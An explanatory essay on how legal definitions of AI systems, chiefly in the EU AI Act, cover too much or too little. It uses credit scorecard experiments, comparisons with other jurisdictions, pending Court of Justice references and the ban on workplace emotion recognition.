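# How Legal Definitions of AI Systems and Banned AI Practices Miss Risks or Catch Harmless Tools

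## How a legal definition decides what a law covers

A statutory definition sets out what a term means within a particular law. In AI regulation, a company must follow the rules attached to a definition only if its product meets that definition, so the rules can cover a harmless product and miss a dangerous one.

A scope clause applies the law to a category, as in "this regulation applies to AI systems", and a definition sets what belongs to that category, as in "AI system means...". Other clauses set who must comply, in which territory and from what date. Lawyers call the things and conduct a law covers its material scope, and most arguments about AI definitions concern this part.

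### Vehicles in the park

The standard teaching example is a sign that bans vehicles from a park. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, traces it to a 1958 debate between two legal philosophers, H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller. Hart used the sign to show that a rule has a core of clear cases, such as an ordinary car, and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Fuller responded with the case of local patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it seems silly to keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell what a rule covers without knowing what the rule is for.

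Suppose the city put up the sign to stop drivers from running people over. The wording is then over-inclusive, because it covers the memorial truck, which does not pose that risk. The same wording is also under-inclusive, because it does not cover a horse galloping across the lawn, which is dangerous to walkers but is not a vehicle.

Whether a definition covers too much or too little depends on the law's purpose. If a city bans vehicles from a park to keep it quiet, the ban needlessly covers an electric car moving slowly along a path and fails to cover a brass band. AI laws tend to have several purposes, such as safety, privacy and equal treatment, so two people can disagree about whether a definition covers too much simply because they are judging it against different purposes.

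A rule can be clear and still cover cases it shouldn't, so vagueness is a separate fault. Schauer thinks "vehicle" was an unlucky choice of word, since someone could argue that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle. He prefers another of Fuller's examples, a rule against sleeping in a railway station. The rule is meant to stop people from living there, but it plainly covers a tired passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train. The passenger is undoubtedly asleep, and in such cases, as Schauer puts it, "our language does not fail us but our law does". The passenger needs an exemption, or a judge willing to depart from the text, because more precise wording would not help him.

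Fuller favoured letting judges depart from a rule's wording to avoid a bad result. Schauer defends the opposite view as at least plausible. On that view, a legal system may have to accept some bad results to stop judges, bureaucrats and police officers from rewriting rules to suit what they think, perhaps mistakenly, is best. The same trade-off arises with AI when a regulator reads a plainly worded ban more narrowly than it is written.

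Drafters also can't foresee everything, and even the most exact term can turn vague when something unexpected comes along. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this "open texture." The problem has been acute for drafters of AI laws. The European Commission published its proposal for an AI law in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out.

### The choices open to a drafter

To fit a law's wording to the risk, a drafter can base it on quite different features of a system or of the people behind it, and most provisions combine several.

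| Choice | What brings a case under the law | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | How the developer built the system | Software trained on labelled examples |
| Function | What the system does | Recognising faces |
| Type of data | What the system works from | Biometric data, such as face, voice or gait |
| Setting | Where someone uses it | Workplaces and schools |
| Intended purpose | The use for which the provider says the system is meant | A product sold for sorting job applications |
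| Intent | What a person was trying to bring about | Building a chatbot in order to encourage self-harm |
| Effect or harm | What happens, or is likely to happen, to people | Significant financial or psychological harm |
| Causal role in a decision | How much the output counts towards the result | A score that replaces a manager's judgement |
| Size threshold | A number that the model or company exceeds | Training compute, revenue or number of users |
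| Triggering event | The moment at which duties begin | The first sale in the EU |
| Exemptions | What the drafter takes back out | Scientific research or national security |

These choices differ in how early anyone can apply them. An engineer can work out a model's training compute, and a regulator can read a product manual, before any customer has used the product. Proving intent requires evidence of what people meant to do, often from internal documents, and nobody can show actual harm until someone has suffered it.

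### The case against the word "AI"

The legal scholar Jonas Schuett argues in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) that policymakers should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to set a law's material scope, because no definition of it is good enough for that purpose. He later revised the paper to cover the Commission's 2021 proposal.

To show this he draws up six requirements for a legal definition, most of them with roots in higher law:

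- It must not be over-inclusive. In the EU this follows from the principle of proportionality, under which the Union may not go further than its objectives require.
- It must not be under-inclusive, or the law will not be effective.
- It must be precise, so that people can determine clearly whether a given case falls under it.
- It must be understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge. Schuett derives this and the demand for precision from the EU principle of legal certainty and from the US vagueness doctrine. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law so vague that ordinary people must guess at its meaning violates due process.
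- It should be practicable, meaning that someone can apply it with little effort and with the information usually to hand.
- It should be flexible enough to survive technical progress. Schuett rests these last two on good legislative practice.

Schuett then scores existing definitions of AI from computer science, legal scholarship and policy papers, and finds that they fail the first three tests. Many of them cover game-playing programs, which need no regulation. Definitions based on success in reaching goals leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, though regulators should worry about such a car. Definitions that refer to human intelligence rely on a term whose meaning has long been disputed. Schuett calls the definitions' understandability and practicability debatable and gives them a clear pass only on flexibility. He acknowledges that the scoring is subjective.

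He proposes instead starting from the risk and describing its main causes, which can be a technical approach, an application, a capability or, preferably, a combination of these. His sample clause covers "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (training on labelled examples).

This approach works well against overreach, but it can make a law cover too little. By his own scores, only one of his three building blocks, applications, passes the test of over-inclusiveness, and none passes the test of under-inclusiveness. Combining them worsens under-inclusiveness because each added element narrows the class of systems covered. The sample clause would not cover a police force using a face recognition tool trained by another method, even though the consequences for the people it misidentifies would be the same.

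Some also object that a law doesn't need a precise definition of AI, because courts deal with imprecise language all the time. Schuett replies that some terms are vaguer than others, that "AI" is a very vague one, and that leaving the definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem.

A harder objection is that a single act covering hiring software, medical devices and chatbots, with common duties and authorities, has to state what these things share. Otherwise each rule would need its own description of the technology, or a rule on hiring tools would reach every paper questionnaire. Schuett partly concedes this. He described the term "AI" in the 2021 proposal as an "empty shell" because two annexes supplied the substance, one listing techniques and the other high-risk uses. He thought the approach reasonable and close to his own. But the legislators dropped the list of techniques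 from the final text, so the law's scope now depends more on its definition of an AI system.

The gateway reply is convincing about over-inclusion but not about under-inclusion. If few legal consequences follow from being an AI system as such, a broad definition does little harm, and the more specific rules can still exclude harmless products. But if a system falls outside the definition, neither the bans nor the high-risk list can cover it, whatever anyone uses it for.

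### The EU AI Act in outline

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the main example of a general AI law whose definitions decide what it covers. It regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An AI system is, roughly, a product that someone uses, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and companies build such products on it. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or model and supplies it under its own name. Some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses a system under its own authority.

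The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page for the public, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. At the top are practices that the Act bans outright in Article 5. The Commission counts nine:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build face recognition databases
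- emotion recognition in workplaces and education
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- live biometric identification by police in public places
- systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Legislators added the last of these in July 2026, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

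High-risk systems, the next tier, are lawful, but their providers must meet requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight, among others. A system can enter this tier in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as exam scoring, recruitment and credit scoring, though a provider can avoid the high-risk classification by documenting that its system poses no significant risk of harm. Annex I lists EU product laws, and AI that serves as a safety component of a product under those laws can also be high-risk if the product needs an outside conformity assessment.

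The Digital Omnibus slightly narrows this second route. EU legislators found that the old definition of "safety component" risked covering more systems than the danger justified, so they excluded AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The tier below high-risk carries transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated images and text so that software can detect them. Most AI falls outside all of these tiers and carries almost no obligations. One duty still applies to providers and deployers of any AI system, which is to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The 2026 amendments softened this duty, and companies need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

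The Act covers general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter. Providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training content. If a model carries "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

Fines follow the same order of seriousness. Under Article 99, breaking one of the bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3%, and the same figures apply to providers of general-purpose AI models. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

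Which authority enforces the Act depends partly on who built the AI system and its underlying model. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. Since the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office is also solely responsible for systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. So a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model falls to the AI Office, while a start-up's recruitment tool that runs on another company's model normally falls to a national authority. The rule for systems built on a company's own model has exceptions, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts.

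The Commission also publishes guidelines on how it interprets the Act. Two sets directly address its scope, one on the definition of an AI system and one on the banned practices. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the text means. They still matter in practice because Article 99 requires member states to take them into account when setting and applying penalties, and because a company deciding whether to launch a product will seldom have a court judgment to guide it.

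The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates, as they stand after the 2026 amendments:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the AI literacy duty and the first eight bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules apply; enforcement starts for these, the bans, AI literacy and general-purpose AI models |
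| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material applies; older generative systems must comply with the marking rule |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in products covered by Annex I |

The Annex III rules for high-risk systems were due on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready in time, so the European Union postponed the rules by sixteen months. It did not postpone the original bans, which companies have had to obey since February 2025, although enforcement began only on 2 August 2026.

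What a law covers can also depend on when a system reaches the market. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A recruitment tool could therefore be exempt from rules that apply to an identical tool released a month later.

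### The United States

The United States has no general AI law like the EU AI Act. Congress did define AI in a defence act for the 2019 fiscal year, as a system that fits any one of five alternative descriptions. The rules come mostly from states and cities, which usually legislate for one problem at a time. San Francisco and Boston, for example, banned their own authorities from using face recognition. Texas, Colorado, California and New York City have since written AI laws with their own definitions, so an employer's hiring software may count as a regulated tool at one of its offices but not at another.

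## The European definition of an AI system, tested on credit scoring

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It has objectives, which may be explicit or implicit, and it "infers" from its input "how to generate outputs". Those outputs, which include decisions, recommendations, predictions and content, can affect a physical or virtual environment.

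Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, since a score can decide whether someone gets a mortgage. But many lenders calculate their scores with decades-old statistical methods, and it is unclear whether those methods count as AI under the Act's definition.

### Why "infers" is the word that matters

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements. An ordinary payroll program, with every tax rule written by hand, meets six of them. It is machine-based, as all software is. It has some autonomy because it calculates the pay by itself once a clerk has typed in the hours, and the Commission excludes only systems that work entirely under manual control. It doesn't learn while in use, but the word "may" in the definition makes adaptiveness optional. Its objective is to calculate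 pay correctly. Its output, the amount of tax to deduct, is arguably a decision. When it sends a payment order to the bank, it influences a virtual environment, which the Commission takes to include data flows and other software.

That leaves "infers" as the only word that can exclude the payroll program. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), researchers at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, agree in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, following the legal scholar Philipp Hacker.

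They see one way in which the autonomy requirement might exclude more programs. The Commission describes an autonomous system as one whose output no human has "explicitly and exactly specified". If that phrase rules out programs that run on human-written rules, autonomy means nearly the same thing as inference. If autonomy just means automation, the payroll program has it.

In everyday English, to "infer" means to draw a conclusion from known facts. Statisticians infer something about a population from a sample, while machine-learning engineers use "inference" to mean running a finished model on new data. The legislators explain in recital 12, part of the Act's preamble, that inference includes both producing the outputs and a capability "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The Commission links the words "infers how to generate outputs" to the period in which developers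 build the system. A spam filter qualifies because it learned from emails that people had labelled as spam or not spam, even if it learns nothing after its release.

Recital 12 lists two kinds of techniques that make inference possible. One is machine learning, and the other is logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which experts write down facts and rules and the program reasons from them. The recital also excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", so the payroll program falls outside the definition.

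Under this approach, a program's legal status depends on how its developers built it. Two programs can give the same answers to the same questions even though only one legally counts as an AI system.

### From a list of techniques to a single verb

The Commission's 2021 proposal relied instead on a list of techniques in an annex, which included machine learning, logic-based methods, and general statistical and optimisation methods. Critics objected that this would cover much conventional software. Poretschkin and Naeven also cite scholars who feared that a fixed list would miss future techniques and doubted that anyone could update it fast enough.

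In 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, circulated a compromise draft that replaced the annex with two recitals describing machine learning and logic-based approaches. The recitals named logistic regression as a machine-learning technique. This statistical method estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as a loan default.

The final text closely follows the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The definition names no technique, and the recitals no longer mention logistic regression, which the 2021 draft had covered as a statistical method and the 2022 draft had covered by name. The omission may reflect a decision to stop covering the method, or it may be a side effect of making the definition neutral about technology. The Commission next mentioned logistic regression in its guidelines, under the heading of systems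 outside the Act.

### What the Commission leaves out

In paragraphs 40 to 51 of the guidelines, the Commission describes four kinds of software that fall outside the definition:

- Tools that improve mathematical optimisation. The examples include machine learning that speeds up weather simulations by approximating turbulence, and machine learning that predicts network traffic so that a satellite can share out its bandwidth.
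- Basic data processing, such as a database search for last month's customers, a standard spreadsheet or a dashboard of sales figures.
- Classical heuristics, meaning rules of thumb for problems too large to solve exactly. The example is a chess program that searches through possible moves and rates positions by a preset formula.
- Simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

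Most of these tools are harmless, and the public would gain little if the Act covered them. But the Commission's reasons for excluding them would also exclude software that can cause harm.

Lenders are worried about paragraph 42, where the Commission excludes systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission accepts that these models can infer, but says that they "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". This contradicts recital 12, under which a model that can infer already goes beyond basic data processing and so passes the test.

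Poretschkin and Naeven find a further confusion in how paragraph 42 treats optimisation. Fitting a regression does involve optimisation, because the computer looks for the weights that make its errors on past cases as small as possible, but so does training a neural network. And a credit model normally predicts who will default, rather than improving or accelerating an optimisation method. They think paragraph 42 can support the view that regression models are not AI, but it also leaves room for the opposite view, that fitting weights to data is already a way of deriving a model from data. Credit industry representatives had asked whether regression models count as AI during the Commission's consultation, and Poretschkin and Naeven report that practitioners and regulators were still unsure after the guidelines came out.

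The Commission adds that long and settled use of a system could indicate that it does only basic data processing. But age is a poor guide to risk, since a method that treats some borrowers unfairly does not become safer through continued use. Age is also a poor guide to whether a system uses inference. Decision trees are a textbook case of machine learning, and researchers published a standard algorithm for growing them in 1984. The Commission does say that long use is only an indication, and it warns against applying the definition mechanically.

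The Commission also brings adaptiveness back into the definition indirectly. It confirms in paragraph 23 that a system need not learn after release to be an AI system, but in paragraph 41 it gives a limited capacity to "adjust autonomously their output" as a reason for leaving some systems out.

Paragraph 49 also excludes every system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". The Commission concedes that such a system may technically use machine learning and excludes it "due to its performance". Neither Article 3(1) nor recital 12 contains a performance test. The paragraph's examples are harmless, such as predicting a share price from its historical average. Taken literally, though, it would also exempt a complicated neural network for ranking loan applicants if the network did no better than a simple rule, so a lender could avoid the Act by buying a bad model.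 Schuett's example of an unreliable self-driving car illustrates the same fault.

The Commission is no clearer about hand-written knowledge. In paragraph 39 it calls early medical expert systems a prominent example of AI. These programs draw conclusions about a patient's symptoms from rules that doctors supplied. But in paragraph 55 it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that rely on predefined rules. It also lists search methods among the techniques that enable inference, but nine paragraphs later it excludes a chess program that works by searching.

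There may be a workable distinction between executing an instruction and inferring. A program that declines every applicant below a certain income just executes an instruction. A program with a separate reasoning engine, which combines hundreds of rules to reach a conclusion that nobody wrote down, does something closer to inferring. But a lender could implement the same lending policy in either form, and an applicant would get the same refusal.

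### Two scorecards from the same records

To sort borderline cases, Poretschkin and Naeven grade systems by how much the data, rather than the developer, shape how the system turns input into output. They start from the usual description of machine learning, in which a developer allows a set of functions, each turning an input x into an output h(x), and the computer uses past examples to find one with small errors. Their levels differ in how much the developer has fixed beforehand.

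| Level | What the data determine | Examples | AI under the Act, in their analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because people fix the whole calculation | Hard-coded rules, averages | No |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Linear and logistic regression | Unclear; the guidelines may exclude it |
| 2 | Which of several ready-made options to use | Automatic selection of input variables | Unclear |
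| 3a | The structure itself, in a form people can read | Decision trees | Yes |
| 3b | The structure itself, without explicit rules | Judging a new case by its nearest past cases | Yes |
| 4 | Also the features that describe the input | Neural networks, language models | Yes |

At level 1, for instance, a developer might decide that the answer must have the form h(x) = ax² + bx + c. The data then determine a, b and c, but the curve can only be a parabola or, if a is zero, a straight line. The scale covers only systems that learn from data, so it doesn't help with expert systems.

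The researchers then built two credit scorecards, which are tables that assign points for facts such as an applicant's income and past late payments. A lender adds up the points to get the applicant's score. Both scorecards used the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, which lists ten facts about each person and whether they fell more than 90 days behind on a payment. The researchers dropped age and number of dependants for ethical reasons. They built the scorecards on 70% of the records and tested them on the other 30%.

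They first had to divide each fact about borrowers, such as income, into ranges. For the semi-automated scorecard, a decision-tree algorithm found the cut-off that best separated defaulters from everyone else, then repeated the search within each part. The best cut-off was the one that most reduced entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each outcome in a group. Entropy is zero when everybody in the group repaid and highest when half defaulted. The researchers also set limits, such as requiring every range to hold at least 5% of borrowers.

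For the manual scorecard they studied tables of default rates and moved the cut-offs themselves until the ranges separated good and bad borrowers well.

In both cases, each range then received a "weight of evidence", which is the natural logarithm of the share of all good borrowers who fall in the range divided by the share of all defaulters who do. In one of the researchers' tables, about 13.1% of good borrowers and 17.6% of defaulters earned no more than 2,692 a month. The weight for that range is ln(0.131/0.176), or roughly −0.30, and the minus sign means that borrowers in the range defaulted more often than average.

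Next, an algorithm selected the facts for the semi-automated scorecard, adding one at a time as long as each improved the scorecard by a minimum amount. For the manual scorecard, the researchers kept the facts with explainable ranges and enough predictive value.

Finally, the researchers used logistic regression to set the points on both scorecards. The formula is P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. Each x is a weight of evidence, and the computer calculates the values of w and b that best fit the past cases. The researchers scaled the results so that 20 extra points double the estimated odds of repayment.

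Poretschkin and Naeven grade a whole workflow by its highest-level component. The semi-automated scorecard is at level 3a because of its decision tree. The manual scorecard is at level 1, since its only learned parts are the numbers in the regression formula. Both final models are logistic regressions, so someone who looked only at them would miss the difference.

The two scorecards performed almost equally well. One measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a scorecard rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The semi-automated scorecard reached 0.8517 and the manual one 0.8502, so the semi-automated scorecard would rank about 15 more of every 10,000 such pairs correctly.

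AUROC can make a scorecard look better than it is when defaults are rare, so the researchers also report average precision. Precision is the share of people flagged as likely defaulters who do default. A lender that flags more people catches more defaulters but usually also flags more good borrowers, and average precision summarises precision across all possible cut-offs. The semi-automated scorecard scored 0.3737 and the manual one 0.3602. About 6.7% of borrowers in the data used to build the scorecards defaulted, so flagging people at random would score around 0.067. The semi-automated scorecard's score is about 4% higher than the manual one's, a difference that might matter to a large bank but that an applicant would not notice.

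The two scorecards also assign similar points. Someone who earns 6,000 a month and has paid 30 to 59 days late once gets −13 points for these two facts on the semi-automated scorecard and −14 on the manual one. The biggest differences are in the income bands, where the algorithm set cut-offs such as 3,332.5 and the researchers preferred round numbers. An applicant who earns 3,200 loses five points for income on the semi-automated scorecard and two on the manual one. This three-point difference changes the estimated odds of repayment by about 11%.

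This example uses only one dataset, smaller than those lenders typically use, and an algorithm might outperform a human by more if there were thousands of variables. Still, it shows that two systems can behave similarly but have different legal status.

The scorecard's status could also change easily. If an expert merges two similar income bands that the algorithm proposed, Poretschkin and Naeven would leave the scorecard at level 3a. If the expert throws out the algorithm's cut-offs and sets new ones, the tree no longer counts. A lender who runs the algorithm, looks at the result and then types in slightly rounder numbers falls between these cases. A regulator could classify that scorecard only with records of who chose each cut-off and why. The researchers who set the manual cut-offs also looked at default rates and tried to maximise a number, so the data shaped their choices too.

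Even the line between levels 2 and 3 can depend on how many options an algorithm has. Suppose it may cut a scale from 0 to 100 only at whole numbers. With one cut, it has 99 options and is just choosing from a list. With ten cuts, it has more than 15 trillion options, far too many to regard as a list somebody drew up in advance.

Paragraph 49 of the guidelines could overturn the grading. If logistic regression is a "basic statistical learning rule", the manual scorecard shows that such a rule can perform practically as well as the semi-automated scorecard. By that argument, neither scorecard would be an AI system, even though an algorithm derived the structure of one of them from data.

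### What is at stake for lenders and borrowers

Whether a scorecard is an AI system determines whether its provider will have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements and whether a refused applicant can ask for an explanation under Article 86.

The Commission's newer guidance doesn't settle whether a manual scorecard is an AI system. O'Connor's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026. According to the Irish law firm William Fry, these confirm that credit scoring models for consumer loans and mortgages are high-risk, whether the lender runs its own model or gets one from another company. But only an AI system can be high-risk, so a lender with a manual scorecard can accept the draft and still argue that it has no AI system to classify.

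There is a reasonable case for leaving simple scorecards out of the definition, but it applies equally to the semi-automated scorecard. Both are tables of points that anyone can read, experts check each step, and banks already document, approve and regularly review them to satisfy their supervisors. An exemption for readable scoring methods would cover both, as would a rule against unfair credit decisions. It is hard to think of a purpose that would justify treating them differently because of where their income bands came from.

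If the Act excludes level 1 systems, its definition is too narrow for credit scoring. A broader reading that includes them would also make every fitted trend line an AI system, even a shop's forecast of ice cream sales, but this would matter little because such forecasts are not on the high-risk list. Counting logistic regression as AI would burden few harmless tools, while excluding it could exempt much of credit scoring, which legislators deliberately listed. The broader reading therefore seems better, though a lender who has relied on paragraph 42 could fairly complain about a lack of warning.

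In the meantime, borrowers have some protection under EU data protection law, which applies whether or not a scorecard counts as AI. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, a commentary on a pending case, describes the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency only calculated a probability, and a bank made the lending decision. The Court held that calculating the figure was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly on" it. That test would treat the two scorecards alike because it depends on the score's role in the decision. Several American laws on automated decision tools also depend on the tool's role.

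### Four programs under five definitions

Other legislators have also had to define AI. The OECD's definition, revised in 2023, is nearly identical to the European one, but it mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, as ways in which AI systems differ. Section 9401 of title 15 of the US Code, from a 2020 law on federal AI research, is closer to an older OECD text and adds a description of how AI works. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, bases its definition on human mental abilities. Texas's AI law, which took effect the same month, uses the OECD's core wording but leaves out autonomy and adaptiveness.

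The table applies each definition to four programs: a spreadsheet that averages a column of figures, a logistic regression that predicts defaults, an expert system that reasons from hand-written rules, and a language-model agent, which plans a task and carries it out using other software. The entries are interpretations of the wording, and a court could disagree with them.

| Definition | Central idea | Spreadsheet average | Logistic regression | Expert system | Language-model agent |
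|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Infers from input how to generate outputs; the recital excludes purely human rules | No | Disputed | Yes with a reasoning engine, no if it only executes fixed rules | Yes |
| OECD | Infers from input how to generate outputs | No | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| US Code | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives; builds models by automated analysis | No | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
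| South Korea | Electronic form of abilities such as learning, reasoning and judgement; some autonomy and adaptability | No | Doubtful | Arguable | Yes |
| Texas | Infers from input how to generate outputs, for any objective | No | Probably | Probably | Yes |

Of the two middle programs, the American definition better fits the regression, while the Korean one better fits the expert system. Under the US Code, an AI system turns what it perceives into models "through analysis in an automated manner". That describes a regression well but an expert system badly, because people built the expert system's model by hand. The Korean law refers to reasoning and judgement, which suits an expert system better than a formula with fitted weights, although the law also mentions adaptability, and a fixed set of rules has little of that. A bank with customers in both countries could find that its regression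 counts as AI in the United States and its expert system counts as AI in Korea.

The OECD and Texas entries are less certain than they look. Neither definition comes with the European exclusion of rules defined only by humans, so both entries depend on how "infers" is interpreted. A Texas judge would have no recital or list of excluded methods to consult.

The agent clearly counts as an AI system under every definition. The EU AI Act doesn't define "AI agent", but it doesn't need to in order to cover these programs, since a language model is the clearest example of a system that has learned from data how to generate outputs. Deciding whether an agent is high-risk is harder, because that depends on its intended purpose. Suppose a company sells an agent as a general office assistant, and a small lender tells it to go through loan applications and pick out the people who are likely to repay.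 The provider never intended the agent for credit scoring. Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so the lender could take on those duties just by typing an instruction.

Language models also make the exclusion for ordinary software harder to apply. Recital 12 exempts programs that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". If a developer has a language model write a payroll program, people didn't define all of its rules alone. The more sensible reading is that the program isn't an AI system, because it still just executes instructions. But the opposite reading is arguable, because the Commission looks at the building phase, when an AI technique produced the rules. That reading would bring a large and growing share of all new software under the definition.

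### The first references to the Court of Justice

A national court that is unsure what an EU law means can put questions to the Court of Justice before deciding the case. The Sofia District Court in Bulgaria has twice asked it about the AI Act. On 25 May 2026, *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) described both requests as still undecided and argued that neither could yet succeed under Article 86, on which both rely. In August, EU Law Radar still listed one of them, C-245/25, as pending.

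In the earlier case, C-806/24, the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria sued a customer over unpaid phone bills. The customer replied that the company's automatic calculation of fees was an automated decision system subject to Article 86(1), according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). That provision gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system.

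*Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists the Bulgarian court's 17 questions. The court asks whether a consumer may learn which algorithm produced an invoice, and whether a judge may demand the source code. It also asks whether lawyers or senior judicial officers "with high moral and ethical standards" must take part when a company uses such a system. Many of the other questions concern ordinary contract law, such as whether Yettel may base its compensation on the standard fee when the customer signed up for a lower promotional one.

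The court does not ask what Article 3(1) means in any of its 17 questions. It seems to assume that an automated invoice falls under the AI Act. But a billing program that multiplies minutes by a tariff is in the same position as the payroll program. Even if it is an AI system, phone bills are not on the high-risk list, so the Court of Justice could dismiss the argument on that ground without interpreting "infers".

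Case C-245/25 comes closer to the definition. In a dispute between two insurers, DZI and Lev Ins, a court expert used software to prepare a report on which the judgment will rest. The software automatically simulates a road accident from data the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The first of ten questions before the EU's top court is whether the high-risk category for the justice system includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". Recital 12 distinguishes between the two. A simulator that applies the laws of motion as programmers wrote them generates automated outcomes without being AI. One that learned from records of past crashes would probably be an AI system, unless the learning only speeds up the physics calculations, in which case the Commission would exclude it.

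The Court may avoid the definition here too. The high-risk category covers AI used by judicial authorities, or on their behalf, to research and interpret facts and law. EU Law Radar points out that an expert is not a judicial authority, so on a literal reading the software falls outside the category. It also questions whether this makes sense, since a biased or mistaken output ends up in the judgment whoever runs the program.

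The Bulgarian court also asks how thoroughly an expert must check and explain the software's output, whether a national court may seek an interpretation of provisions that do not apply yet, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began before it applied. If the Court of Justice answers no to either of the last two questions, it may never rule on the questions about the software.

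## The European ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools

The EU AI Act bans software only if it counts as an AI system and fits one of the descriptions in Article 5. One of these concerns emotion recognition software, which is meant to identify what a person feels, typically from their face or voice. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list several uses of such software, including recruitment, checking whether employees are bored and monitoring pupils' attention.

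The Commission did not propose this ban in 2021, as Marassi notes in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025). Two EU data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, called the use of AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" highly undesirable, according to *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. They asked for a general ban with exceptions for certain health or research uses. The legislators adopted a ban that contains the same phrase but applies only at work and in education.

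### The ban and the definition

Article 5(1)(f) contains the ban. Article 3(39) defines "emotion recognition system", a term that appears elsewhere in the Act but not in the ban.

| | Article 5(1)(f), the ban | Article 3(39), the definition |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | "infer emotions of a natural person" | "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" |
| What it works from | Not stated | The person's biometric data |
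| Where | Workplaces and education institutions | Anywhere |
| Exceptions | Medical or safety reasons | None |
| Consequence | Nobody may sell the system for this purpose or use it in this way | High-risk requirements and a duty to inform people |

An employer might run software on staff messages to find out who is unhappy. The software infers the emotions of people at work, which seems to be enough for the ban to apply. But the definition of an "emotion recognition system" requires biometric data, and this software doesn't analyse anyone's face, voice or movements. Whether the employer is breaking the law depends on whether the biometric requirement also applies to the ban.

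### Reading biometric data into the ban

The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data. In paragraph 245 of the guidelines, it argues that the ban should have a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition "for consistency reasons". On this reading, the ban covers software that infers emotions from the way someone types, but not software that detects the tone of a written text.

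There are good arguments for this narrower reading. In recital 44, the legislators explain the ban and link the risk of discrimination and intrusion to inferring emotions from biometric data. Under the broader reading, a text tool would be banned for use on office staff, but oddly, none of the Act's emotion recognition rules would apply if it were used on a shop's customers. The ban would also cover some harmless products, such as an email program that warns an employee that her draft sounds angry. Given the size of the fines, a court might hesitate to apply the ban to such a program.

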